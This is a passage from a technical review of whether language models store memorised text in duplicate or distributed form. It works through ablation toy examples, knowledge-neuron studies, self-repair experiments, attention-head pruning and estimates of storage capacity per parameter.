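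The argument assumes that switching on extra neurons never prevents recall that a smaller set can produce. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this property monotonicity. Where it holds, they prove the stronger result that the smallest removal set is the smallest set that overlaps every sufficient set, and the smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that overlaps every removal set. Their experiments used small image-recognition networks, and nobody has yet tried this on memorised text.

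A toy network from the same paper shows that monotonicity can fail. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts with the values $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. The network combines all six parts with $\oplus$ and outputs $x_2$. Part 1 alone also outputs $x_2$, and so do parts 2 and 4 together, which makes two separate sufficient sets. The bound would therefore have required two ablations to break the full network, but switching off part 1 alone breaks it, because the other five parts cancel out to 0.

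Some neurons in language models make the right token less likely and get a negative score from Zero-Out. They could cause the same problem, because a set might be sufficient only while such a neuron is off. The bound holds if we count only sets that stay sufficient whatever other neurons are on, but checking every combination is impossible in a large model. In practice, the bound is a guide to how many ablations to expect.

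### Two neurons, either of which is enough

Suppose the correct token is "979" and the strongest competing token starts 4 points ahead in raw score. Neurons A and B both feed a later neuron, which switches fully on if at least one of them is active and then adds 10 to the score of "979". The lead of "979" is therefore 6 with A, B or both on, and −4 with neither. If we ignore all other tokens, a lead of $L$ gives "979" a probability of $\sigma(L)$, which is 0.9975 (a loss of 0.0025) with at least one of A and B on and 0.018 (a loss of 4.02) with neither.

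Ablating either A or B alone doesn't change the loss, so Zero-Out gives each a score of zero, but ablating both raises the loss by 4.02. Integrated gradients would divide the score between them if they were in the same layer, but would give each zero if they were in different layers, because each would be scored while the other stayed fully active.

A sparse mask behaves differently. It minimises the loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each neuron it keeps, so the costs are

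$$0.0025 + 2\lambda \ \text{(both)}, \qquad 0.0025 + \lambda \ \text{(one)}, \qquad 4.02 \ \text{(neither)} .$$

For any $\lambda$ between zero and about 4, keeping exactly one neuron minimises the objective. If the mask keeps A, the located set is sufficient, but ablating it has no effect.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate and argue that the usual searches, which remove connections from a working model, can't recover such gates in full. Gradient scores miss every connection in the gate, while a mask tends to keep one, and which one depends partly on the mask's starting values. Rerunning the mask search with different starting values is therefore an easy first check for duplicates, although the results can also vary for other reasons.

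Ablating A before scoring B can expose B, raising its Zero-Out score from 0 to 4.02. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small identifies who received something in a sentence, uses this idea to test whether a component belongs in a circuit. The test looks for a group of other components whose removal makes that component matter. With two parallel circuits, that group is the entire other circuit.

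### Ten neurons that each supply a share

Now suppose that the rival starts 8 points ahead and ten neurons each add 1 to the score of "979". With all ten on, "979" leads by 2. Ablating any one neuron leaves a lead of 1, but ablating any two brings the lead to zero, and "979" no longer ranks first. Every sufficient set therefore contains at least nine of the ten neurons, so any two sufficient sets overlap. "979" still ranks first after the loss of any single neuron, even though the model stores no second copy.

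Zero-Out gives each neuron a score of 0.19, the rise in loss when the lead falls from 2 to 1. Ablating both neurons raises the loss by 0.57, which is 1.5 times the sum of their separate scores. This surplus is weak evidence of copies, because here it comes entirely from the curve that turns the model's output scores into probabilities. The lead falls by exactly 1 for each neuron ablated, which makes it a better measure than loss or accuracy for telling the arrangements apart.

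The picture changes if the margin is large. With $n$ neurons that each add 1 and a rival that starts $b$ points ahead, where $b$ is a whole number smaller than $n$,

$$\text{smallest sufficient set} = b+1, \qquad \text{smallest removal set} = n-b ,$$

and the number of separate sufficient sets is $n/(b+1)$, rounded down. If the rival starts only 2 points ahead, the lead is 8, any seven neurons can go, and any three are enough. Ten neurons contain three separate groups of three, so this arrangement meets the formal definition of duplicate storage, even though the model has no particular groups that act as copies. The bound also turns out to be loose, since it requires at least three ablations and the model needs eight.

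So the difference between duplicate and distributed storage is partly one of degree, and memorised text is likely to have a margin. Greedy decoding picks the correct token whenever its logit is higher than every rival's, but a larger lead further reduces the training loss. Against a single rival, a probability of 0.98 requires a lead of $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.9$. A model that recites a passage with near certainty can therefore lose part of its support for most tokens and still get them right, so recitation should survive a small ablation even without duplicate storage.

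Chen, Yang and colleagues call the additive arrangement an ADDER gate. To distinguish it from an OR gate, they also run the experiment in reverse, starting from a run on an altered prompt and restoring the original activations. Equivalently, in the two-neuron example, switching both neurons off and then turning A back on restores the full lead of 6. Turning one of the ten neurons back on moves the lead only from −8 to −7. In an AND gate, every input is necessary, so restoring a single input does nothing, while ablating a single input breaks the gate.

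They tested this on GPT-2 small. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output, while removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is less informative than it sounds because they classify a connection as part of an OR gate if the restoring search finds it and the removing search does not, which already favours connections whose removal does little. The combined search is still useful for finding candidates, as long as a separate experiment then ablates the supposed copies together.

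### Identical parts and different parts in biology

Biologists distinguish between redundancy, where several identical parts have the same function, and degeneracy, where structurally different parts can perform the same function. Edelman and Gally (2001) developed the idea of degeneracy in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, and research on factual recall has since borrowed the term for "degenerate knowledge neurons".

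Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, describe two genes in the worm *C. elegans*, *gap-1* and *sli-1*, that both restrain the signal telling cells to form the vulva. Disabling either gene alone leaves the final pattern of cells normal, but disabling both produces too many vulval cells. This looks like the two-neuron example, although the genes are not copies. One inhibits a protein in the signalling pathway, and the other helps break down the receptor that starts the signal.

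Félix and Wagner call this distributed robustness. In a separate paper, Wagner argues from large-scale gene deletion studies that distributed robustness matters at least as much as backup copies for an organism's ability to survive mutations. Evolution can duplicate whole genes, but ordinary training has no step that copies a neuron, so exact copies are presumably less likely in language models than in genomes. Duplicate storage includes both backups with similar weights and those without, because the difference doesn't matter for removing text. Comparing weights would find only the identical copies.

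Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) proposed a measure of degeneracy based on mutual information, which is the number of bits that one set of variables reveals about another. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, give it as

$$D_N(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right].$$

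$X$ is a system of $n$ units and $O$ is its output. The superscript $P$ means that the experimenter adds random noise to the units in question. The first term is the average information that the output shares with a noisy subset of $k$ units, and the second is the amount expected if information grew in proportion to the number of units. Degeneracy is high when small subsets have a large influence on the output.

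The two-neuron example shows a problem with the measure, which can classify the same OR gate as degenerate or the opposite depending on whether its neurons are normally on or off. Suppose the noise switches a neuron on or off with equal probability, and the output is whether at least one neuron is on. If both are normally on, randomising one never changes the output, so that neuron shares 0 bits with it. When both are randomised, together they share 0.81 bits with the output, and the measure is $0 - 0.41 = -0.41$. If both are normally off, a single randomised neuron fully determines the output and shares 1 bit with it, so the measure is $1 - 0.41 = 0.59$.

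Kocaoglu and Alexander also got negative values for individual networks, and they say the biological meaning of these values is unclear. Their networks had ten nodes. They consider the calculation infeasible even for moderately sized systems, because a network of 100 binary nodes already has about $10^{30}$ states. For a model the size of GPT2-XL, targeted ablation is the only realistic option.

### Superposition and shared neurons

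A single neuron can also help store several texts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses small trained networks to show how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, and each has its own direction in the space of activations. With more features than neurons, these directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other. The network can still represent them well if few are active at once.

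Take three features and two neurons, and allow negative activations for simplicity. The features' directions are

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces negative values with zero. If only $f_2$ is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½, which become zero. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active, their readings each drop to ½ because the two features interfere.

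Ablating the second neuron leaves $f_1$ intact, but $f_2$ and $f_3$ now produce the same activations and each reads as ¼, so the network can no longer distinguish them. Neither feature has a copy elsewhere. Superposition therefore predicts that losing one neuron will damage several features, not that features will have backup copies. If anything, it makes copies less likely, because each copy takes up room and adds interference.

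*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies rare features as natural candidates for superposition because they are seldom active at the same time. A model seldom has to recite pi and a mailing address at the same position, so the two could share neurons with little interference. But neurons can also serve several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that two features at right angles can share the same two neurons if the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. Chang and colleagues found that ablating the neurons for one address also damaged recall of other addresses, which is evidence of shared neurons but doesn't establish superposition.

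### Changes that begin only after the damage

In the two-neuron example, B is active all along. In self-repair, something in the network changes in response to the ablation. Suppose a neuron supplies 5 points of a lead of 6. After its ablation, a later layer adds 3 points more than before, and the lead falls only to 4. To detect this, the experimenter repeats the ablation while holding all later activations at their original values. The lead then falls to 1, and comparing the two drops gives the repaired share:

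$$1 - \frac{2}{5} = 60\% .$$

A later layer can make such a repair without storing a second copy of the text. It might strengthen whichever token is ahead, or stop suppressing a token that has become less certain. If the later layer can supply "979" even when every earlier source is turned off, it amounts to a duplicate that is normally inactive.

### Redundancy in the text itself

"Redundancy" has yet another meaning in research on training data. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use it for how predictable the tokens in a prefix are, and treat the number of repetitions as a separate factor. They report that about 79% of the sequences memorised by Pythia models have low redundancy, and that changing a prefix disrupts these sequences about twice as much as the rest.

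The group labels may be reversed. Their formula subtracts a negative quantity, so it gives higher values to less predictable text. They report average redundancy between 4.15 and 4.45, but redundancy is a share and can't exceed 1. Those values would fit entropy in bits, which has a maximum of 5 for a 32-token prefix and also rises as text becomes less predictable. If they measured entropy, the labels are the wrong way round. Either way, the result describes the text and isn't evidence of how many copies the weights contain.

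Repeating a text in the training data doesn't necessarily create extra copies of it in the model. The training signal on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. At $P = 0.98$, the signal from another exposure is about 2% as strong as it would be if the model gave the token almost no chance, so there is little pressure to store the same text again in other neurons. Duplicates could still form if training on other data damaged the model's memory of a text and later exposures repaired it using different neurons. Eichin and colleagues found this cycle of damage and repair for recited texts, but did not establish whether the repairs use different neurons.

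### What each arrangement predicts

The predictions below assume that the experimenter tracks the right token's lead as well as whether the model gets the token right.

| Test | Duplicate storage | Distributed storage with a margin | Shared neurons | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one neuron | Recall survives, often with no change in lead | Lead shrinks a little, recall survives | Other texts may change too | Lead shrinks by less than the neuron supplied |
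| Ablate the located set | Recall survives if one copy is intact | Recall fails once the margin is gone | Other texts suffer too | Recall lasts longer than the separate shares suggest |
| Ablate random neurons | Recall survives unless every copy fails | Recall survives up to a threshold | Several texts can suffer at once | Small losses partly disappear |
| Search again with the located set off | Finds another set that works alone | Finds weaker remains, or nothing | No prediction for the same text; searches on other texts overlap | Finds later parts that scored low before |
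| Retrain on part of the removed text | The rest can return if a copy survives but the model had lost access to it | The rest can return without any copy | Related texts may return too | The rest can return if later parts strengthen what remains |

Random ablation distinguishes duplicate from distributed storage poorly when it turns off few neurons. If each relevant neuron has a 10% chance of being off, the two-neuron arrangement survives 99% of the time and the ten-neuron one 74%. At 0.5%, the rate in Chang and colleagues' larger random ablation, both survive more than 99.8% of the time.

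That experiment is evidence against long chains of indispensable neurons. If a token needed every one of 150 neurons, ablating a random 0.5% of neurons would leave all 150 intact only 47% of the time. Even with two such chains, at least one would survive only 72% of the time. Yet random ablation hardly lowered Pythia-6.9B's accuracy. Either few neurons are indispensable to each token, or recall has enough margin to survive losing some of the neurons it uses.

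A second search is more informative if the first set of neurons stays off while it runs. With duplicate storage, the search finds a new set of neurons, and the lead stays high until the last copy is gone. If ten neurons instead share the support for a lead of 8, removing three at a time lowers it to 5, 2 and then −1, so each round finds weaker support. To establish that there are two copies, one would also run the model with only the first set on, with only the second on, and with both off. The first two runs should produce the token and the third should not.

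Retraining is the easiest of these tests to misread. In the ten-neuron example, turning off two neurons leaves "979" exactly level with its rival, so training that raises its score even slightly will bring it back. A quick return shows that something remained, in this case the other eight neurons, but not that it was a complete copy. With pi, one could retrain the ablated model on the first hundred digits and test it on the next hundred, then do the same with a model that had never memorised any of these digits. If only the ablated model recovered the second hundred, they must have come from weights that the ablation left in place.

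## Experiments on backup and duplication in trained models

Research on duplicate storage in language models grew out of the search for the neurons behind individual facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave models sentences with a blank to fill and used integrated gradients to score how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the right answer. They called the highest-scoring neurons knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it.

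Dai and colleagues reported two to five neurons per fact, but that range partly reflects how the search was set up. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They kept neurons that reached 20% of the top score in at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted the 70% threshold until between two and five neurons remained. A search like this can't show that a fact depends on fifty neurons. Dai and colleagues also noted that the interactions between knowledge neurons remained under-explored, and redundancy is one such interaction.

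### Pairs of neurons with a joint effect

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, reported that separate sets of neurons can express the same fact. Suppose a search locates ten neurons for the capital of Tanzania. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 alone, or neurons 3, 4 and 5 alone, hardly changes the probability of "Dodoma", but suppressing all five lowers it a lot. The researchers call such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology.

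Let $N$ be the located neurons and $P(X)$ the probability of the right answer when only the neurons in $X$, out of those in $N$, are on. A set $d$ is degenerate if

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus s) \le T_{\text{low}} \ \text{ for every proper subset } s \text{ of } d, \qquad P(N) - P(N \setminus d) > T_{\text{high}} .$$

With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ subsets to try, so they looked only for pairs. They first suppressed each neuron alone and kept those that made little difference. Then they suppressed these neurons two at a time and recorded every pair that made a large difference. They found such pairs in two multilingual models. Because a multilingual model might hold one copy of a fact per language, they repeated the search in the monolingual models BERT and GPT-2 and found pairs there too.

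The definition also includes neurons that have no backup. In the earlier example of ten neurons that each add 1 point to a lead of 2, the right token's probability is 0.88 with all ten on, 0.73 with one off and 0.50 with two off. If $T_{\text{low}}$ is 0.2 and $T_{\text{high}}$ is 0.3, all 45 pairs count as degenerate, although the token ranks first only when at least nine of the ten neurons are on.

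Chen, Cao and colleagues don't report how far the probability fell for the pairs they found. They instead used the neurons' activity to tell true statements from false ones, and in GPT-2 this worked better than asking the model directly (an F1 score of 0.415 against 0.021). This tests whether the neurons respond to correct answers, which neurons without backup could do just as well.

The same team published the missing figures about six months later, when it used its old method as a baseline. On a different set of facts, suppressing both neurons of a pair lowered the answer's probability by an average of 0.89% in GPT-2 and 1.99% in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. These drops are so small that the pairs provide little evidence that the models store two copies of a fact.

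### Larger groups of neurons

In the later paper, *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) dropped the restriction to pairs. They treated two located neurons in adjacent layers as close if the connection weight between them was large. For neurons in layers further apart, they added up the distances along the shortest path. They then raised a distance threshold from zero, merging neurons into groups as it reached the distance between them, and counted a group as stable if it stayed the same over a wide range of thresholds. For a group to pass the final filter, the model also had to give the right answer a probability of at least 0.3 with that group active and, apparently, the other groups suppressed.

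The table shows the average percentage drop in the answer's probability when some of a fact's groups were suppressed (from one to all but one) and when all of them were suppressed.

| Groups per fact | GPT-2, some off | GPT-2, all off | LLaMA2-7B, some off | LLaMA2-7B, all off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 | 53 | 2.8 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 44 | 4.3 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 92 | 6.4 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 11 | 53 | 8.4 | 49.9 |
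| 6 | 3.1 | 32 | 9.8 | 29.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 50.1 |

Over all group counts in GPT-2, the damage averaged 9.32% when some groups were suppressed and 55.60% when all were. This is much better evidence than the results from pairs, and close to the test needed to show duplicate storage. When the team grouped the neurons with K-means, a standard clustering method, suppressing some groups did nearly as much damage as suppressing all of them (34.42% against 38.86%), so the result depends on how the neurons are grouped.

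The groups may still not be copies, because part of the contrast comes from how they were selected. The filter keeps only groups that maintain a reasonable probability when active, and the test measures how well the probability is maintained while at least one group is active. Selecting the groups on some wordings of a question and testing them on others would reduce this problem.

Groups that simply add to the right answer's score could also produce such numbers. Suppose four groups each add 2.5 points and the answer leads by 8. Suppressing them one by one cuts the lead to 5.5, 3, 0.5 and −2, which leaves the answer's probability 0.4%, 5%, 38% and 88% below its starting value. The average drop across all the ways of suppressing one to three groups is 13%, against 88% for suppressing all four. The reported figures for four groups in GPT-2 are 12% and 92%. Chen, Cao and colleagues point out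 that their curves turn sharply when the last group is suppressed, but probability curves can do this even when the lead falls in equal steps. Plotting the lead would show whether one group makes the others unnecessary.

The paper's arithmetic also needs checking, because it lists a 125.5% drop in probability for twelve groups in LLaMA2, and a probability can't fall by more than 100%.

In LLaMA2, suppressing both neuron groups for a two-group fact lowers the answer's probability by only 15.6%, so most of the support for these facts lies outside the located neurons. The team also concludes that larger models have more degeneracy, but this rests on two models and on the assumption that better performance in tasks using these neurons indicates more degeneracy. In the suppression test, the difference between suppressing some groups and suppressing all of them is smaller in LLaMA2 than in GPT-2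 for every group count from two to six. This work therefore gives little support to Eichin and colleagues' suggestion that larger models replicate their recall mechanism.

### What a knowledge neuron responds to

Niu and colleagues doubt that such neurons store knowledge. They ran the search on grammar in BERT, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "those" has to agree with "horses". They found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. The search identified the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those".

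Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words that the search had never used, such as "both" and "several". The probability of "scattered" fell too, although it isn't a plural word (as in "scattered rioting") and only occurs more often before plural nouns. The neuron therefore doesn't seem to track grammatical number alone. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

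Suppressing the number neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for editing facts through knowledge neurons, depending on the model and the dataset. The probabilities shift but the answer usually stays the same, so the rest of the network must provide enough support for it. The network could hold a second copy of the information, or the answer could have led the alternatives by enough to survive the change. These experiments don't show which explanation is right.

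The result also suggests another explanation for the degenerate groups. One group might make capital cities in general more likely, and another might do the same for places in Tanzania. With some help from the rest of the network, either could keep "Dodoma" as the top answer without containing the fact. Suppressing each group and asking about other capitals and other Tanzanian towns would test this. Chen, Cao and colleagues expect their neurons to serve several facts, but their suppression figures cover only the fact in question.

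A model may also store a fact separately for different wordings. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT2-XL so that it recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". A memorised sequence has one fixed wording, so this kind of backup is more limited. However, Huang and colleagues found that altered prompts can retrieve a text that the original prompt no longer retrieves.

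### How much of an ablated effect returns

*The Hydra Effect* examines what changes after an ablation, whereas the experiments on facts described so far compare sets of neurons that are active from the start. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts and tracked the raw score of the model's top token.

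One experiment compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is ablated, including the effects of any resulting changes in later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

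Later layers compensated for ablated attention in two ways. Ablating the attention in layer 18, for example, made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The balance between them shifted with depth, and for ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the feed-forward layers.

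Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for missing units because dropout randomly switches units off during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Only the extra attention could be a backup, because a feed-forward layer that pushes down less adds no information about baseball. Even the extra attention may be just a second route to one stored fact, since two attention heads can copy the same information. The experiment worked with whole layers and didn't trace where layer 20 got its information.

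### Repair without a spare part

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, shifted the study of self-repair from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect.

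Self-repair appeared in the later layers of several model families, but it was partial on average and very uneven. When the same head was removed, later parts of the model might make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on the next. A single repair percentage for a model, or even for a head, is therefore of little use for estimating repair on any particular prediction.

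One of the mechanisms involves no other head or neuron. Before a model computes its token scores, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, $z$ is the correct token's score and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

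$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D .$$

Suppose the correct token scores 15, its closest rival scores 12, and the ablated head contributed 0.5 to the correct token's score and nothing to the rival's. With $S/S' = 1.02$, the correct token's score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, a repair of 58% when measured on that score alone. But the rival's score rises to 12.24, so the correct token's lead falls from 3 to 2.55. Without the change in the divisor, the lead would have fallen to 2.5, so only 10% of the lost lead is recovered. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so apart from the effect of a constant term in some models, this mechanism can't return the correct token to first place, as greedy decoding would require to continue the memorised text.

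Rushing and Nanda estimate this contribution at around 30%, but they describe that figure as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another. They advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resampled activations, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

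Self-repair can also come from neurons that cancel part of an earlier head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the correct token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. The experimenter records 0.7 points of self-repair, although the model never had a replacement for the head. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron with the largest such effect offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases examined. Different prompts involved different neurons. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

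Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative account, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the current state. If one head fails to reduce an error, a later head can still do so. In GPT-2 small, some heads that copy a name only after the usual heads are removed also copy names on other text when no heads are removed. Backup is easy in this case because the name is in the prompt. The next digits of pi are not in the prompt, so a later part of the network could supply them only by using weights that contain them. Self-repair when a model recites memorised text could therefore be better evidence of a second copy than self-repair of name copying, as long as one rules out the two mechanisms above.

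In informal observations, the rest of the model doesn't seem to compensate for losing heads that look at the previous token or continue a repeated pattern. This fits the Pythia-1B result, where losing a single head in layer 0 ended almost every recitation.

### Neighbouring layers that cancel each other

More recent work suggests that cancellation is routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo, these vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They should point in similar or unrelated directions if each layer only built on the last. The pattern appeared only later in OLMo's training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

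To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. Doubling the contribution made the next layer's output oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output shifted towards the missing contribution, as if replacing part of it. This shift was strongest in the early layers. The researchers caution that it may be a separate form of self-repair, and that removing the contribution creates a state that never occurs in normal use.

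Ablating a layer in one of these models partly removes content that the next layer would have cancelled anyway, so the output may change little even though nothing has compensated for the missing layer. Numbers were among the tokens with the most cancellation, which could matter for reciting pi, but Patrawala and colleagues didn't test memorised text. GPT-2 didn't show the pattern, and Pythia wasn't among the families they studied, so it may not affect most existing experiments on recitation. Repeating those experiments on newer models would call for care.

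### Attention heads that Wikipedia text does not need

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's work bears more directly on verbatim text. The 729 attention heads they removed from GPT2-XL were redundant for predicting Wikipedia text but not for reciting memorised sequences. Without them, the model failed to recite 91.5% of the sequences it had recited before. This doesn't necessarily mean that its accuracy per token fell much. If errors were independent, a model that got 92.6% of tokens right would complete only 8.5% of 32-token suffixes.

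In the intact GPT2-XL, the top token's score exceeded the runner-up's by an average of 7.68 points in memorised text and 2.02 in other text. One would expect a large margin for memorised text, because training keeps rewarding higher confidence. After the pruning, the margins fell to 3.86 and 1.76. The top token may be wrong after pruning, so the correct token has probably lost even more of its lead than these averages suggest.

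A lead that shrinks by half is consistent with distributed storage, or at least distributed access, in which many heads each contribute something. The remaining heads showed little sign of taking over. Their attention on memorised text became more diffuse, with average entropy (a measure of spread) rising from 1.27 to 3.53.

As a control, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed the same number of heads at random, repeating this with five selections. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 396 chosen heads left 2,875 of 20,000 recitations and slightly improved perplexity, from 7.56 to 7.32. Removing 396 random heads left 4,326 recitations and raised perplexity to 18.30. The choice of heads therefore affected ordinary prediction much more than recitation. The control shows that the method spares ordinary text, but not that the chosen heads specialise in memorised text.

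They also chose heads with a second benchmark, LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage. Removing the 558 heads chosen this way from GPT2-XL left 1,133 of 5,540 recitations, with accuracy on the benchmark still at about 61%. They infer from the two experiments that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. The inference is reasonable, but the two selections must share at least 87 heads, because they contain 729 and 558 heads and the model has only 1,200. This smaller set of shared heads could account for much of the effect. The paper doesn't report the overlap.

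Recitation mostly failed when the heads were removed, so these results aren't evidence of spare copies. They are only weak evidence against them, though, because removing so many heads could disable the copies too. Suppose GPT2-XL had ten separate routes to a text, each needing five particular heads. Removing 729 heads at random would leave at least one route intact only about 9% of the time. A better search for copies would train the gates on the memorised sequences themselves, then repeat the search with the first set of heads removed.

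### Memorised labels in image classifiers

Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for where image classifiers store memorised examples. They studied networks trained on data that included wrong labels, which are a clean test because a network can learn them only by memorising. They found that memorisation often depended on a small set of neurons, sometimes in different layers, and wasn't confined to the last layer or to any few layers.

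If a few neurons determine whether the network can recall a label, the network has no working backup for that label. This is fairly direct evidence against duplicate storage in these classifiers. It also shows that memory can be spread over layers and still involve only a few neurons.

They then designed a form of training that puts memorised examples in neurons chosen beforehand. Some neurons are always active, and others are active only when a particular example comes up. After training, switching off the example-specific neurons cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 0.1% for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and from 99% to 3% for small photographs (CIFAR10). Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell only slightly, and the images the network now got wrong were mostly unusual or ambiguous.

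Like the injection test, this doesn't show where unrestricted training would have stored the examples. The result for labels also may not apply to text. A memorised label is a single choice among ten classes, whereas a recitation is a long series of choices among tens of thousands of tokens, so the few neurons that could be enough to store a label might be far too few for a passage of text.

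## How many weights a memorised sequence needs

If a model uses far more weights to recite a passage than it would need to store it once, the surplus could be a sign of spare copies. To compare the two, we need to know how many bits of information the passage contains and how many bits a trained model can store per parameter. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

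### Measuring capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models can store. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people, whose birth dates, universities and employers they chose at random. Random facts can't be inferred from other facts, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much a model had to store: about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. When models saw each fact 1,000 times in training, the best stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

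They then rounded the trained weights, which had 16 bits each. Rounding to 8 bits had a negligible effect on capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. So each weight can be slightly wrong without much loss of capacity. This is a form of redundancy, but it doesn't imply that the model has a second set of weights that could take over from the first.

Allen-Zhu and Li stress that their figure isn't about word-for-word memorisation, since their models could use the facts to answer questions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, came closer to verbatim text by training small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits. For $N$ sequences $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the amount a model has memorised is

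$$704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 P_\theta(x_i) .$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to write down the sequences with the model's help. It is zero if the model predicts every token with certainty, and $704N$ if the model has learned nothing. Morris and colleagues kept enlarging the dataset until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

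The 3.6 figure is a lower bound because training may not find the most efficient weights. It also comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and applying it to a model 75 times larger assumes the trend continues.

These two numbers are often quoted, but later estimates vary. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on random facts and got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and got only 0.78. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they know, uses a range of 2 to 4.

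The last column of the table shows how many parameters would be needed to store 100 digits of pi at each rate. A digit carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so 100 digits carry about 332 bits.

| Estimate | Material | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | about 3.6 | 92 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 | 152 to 163 |
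| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | about 2 | 166 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | about 1 | 332 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 423 |

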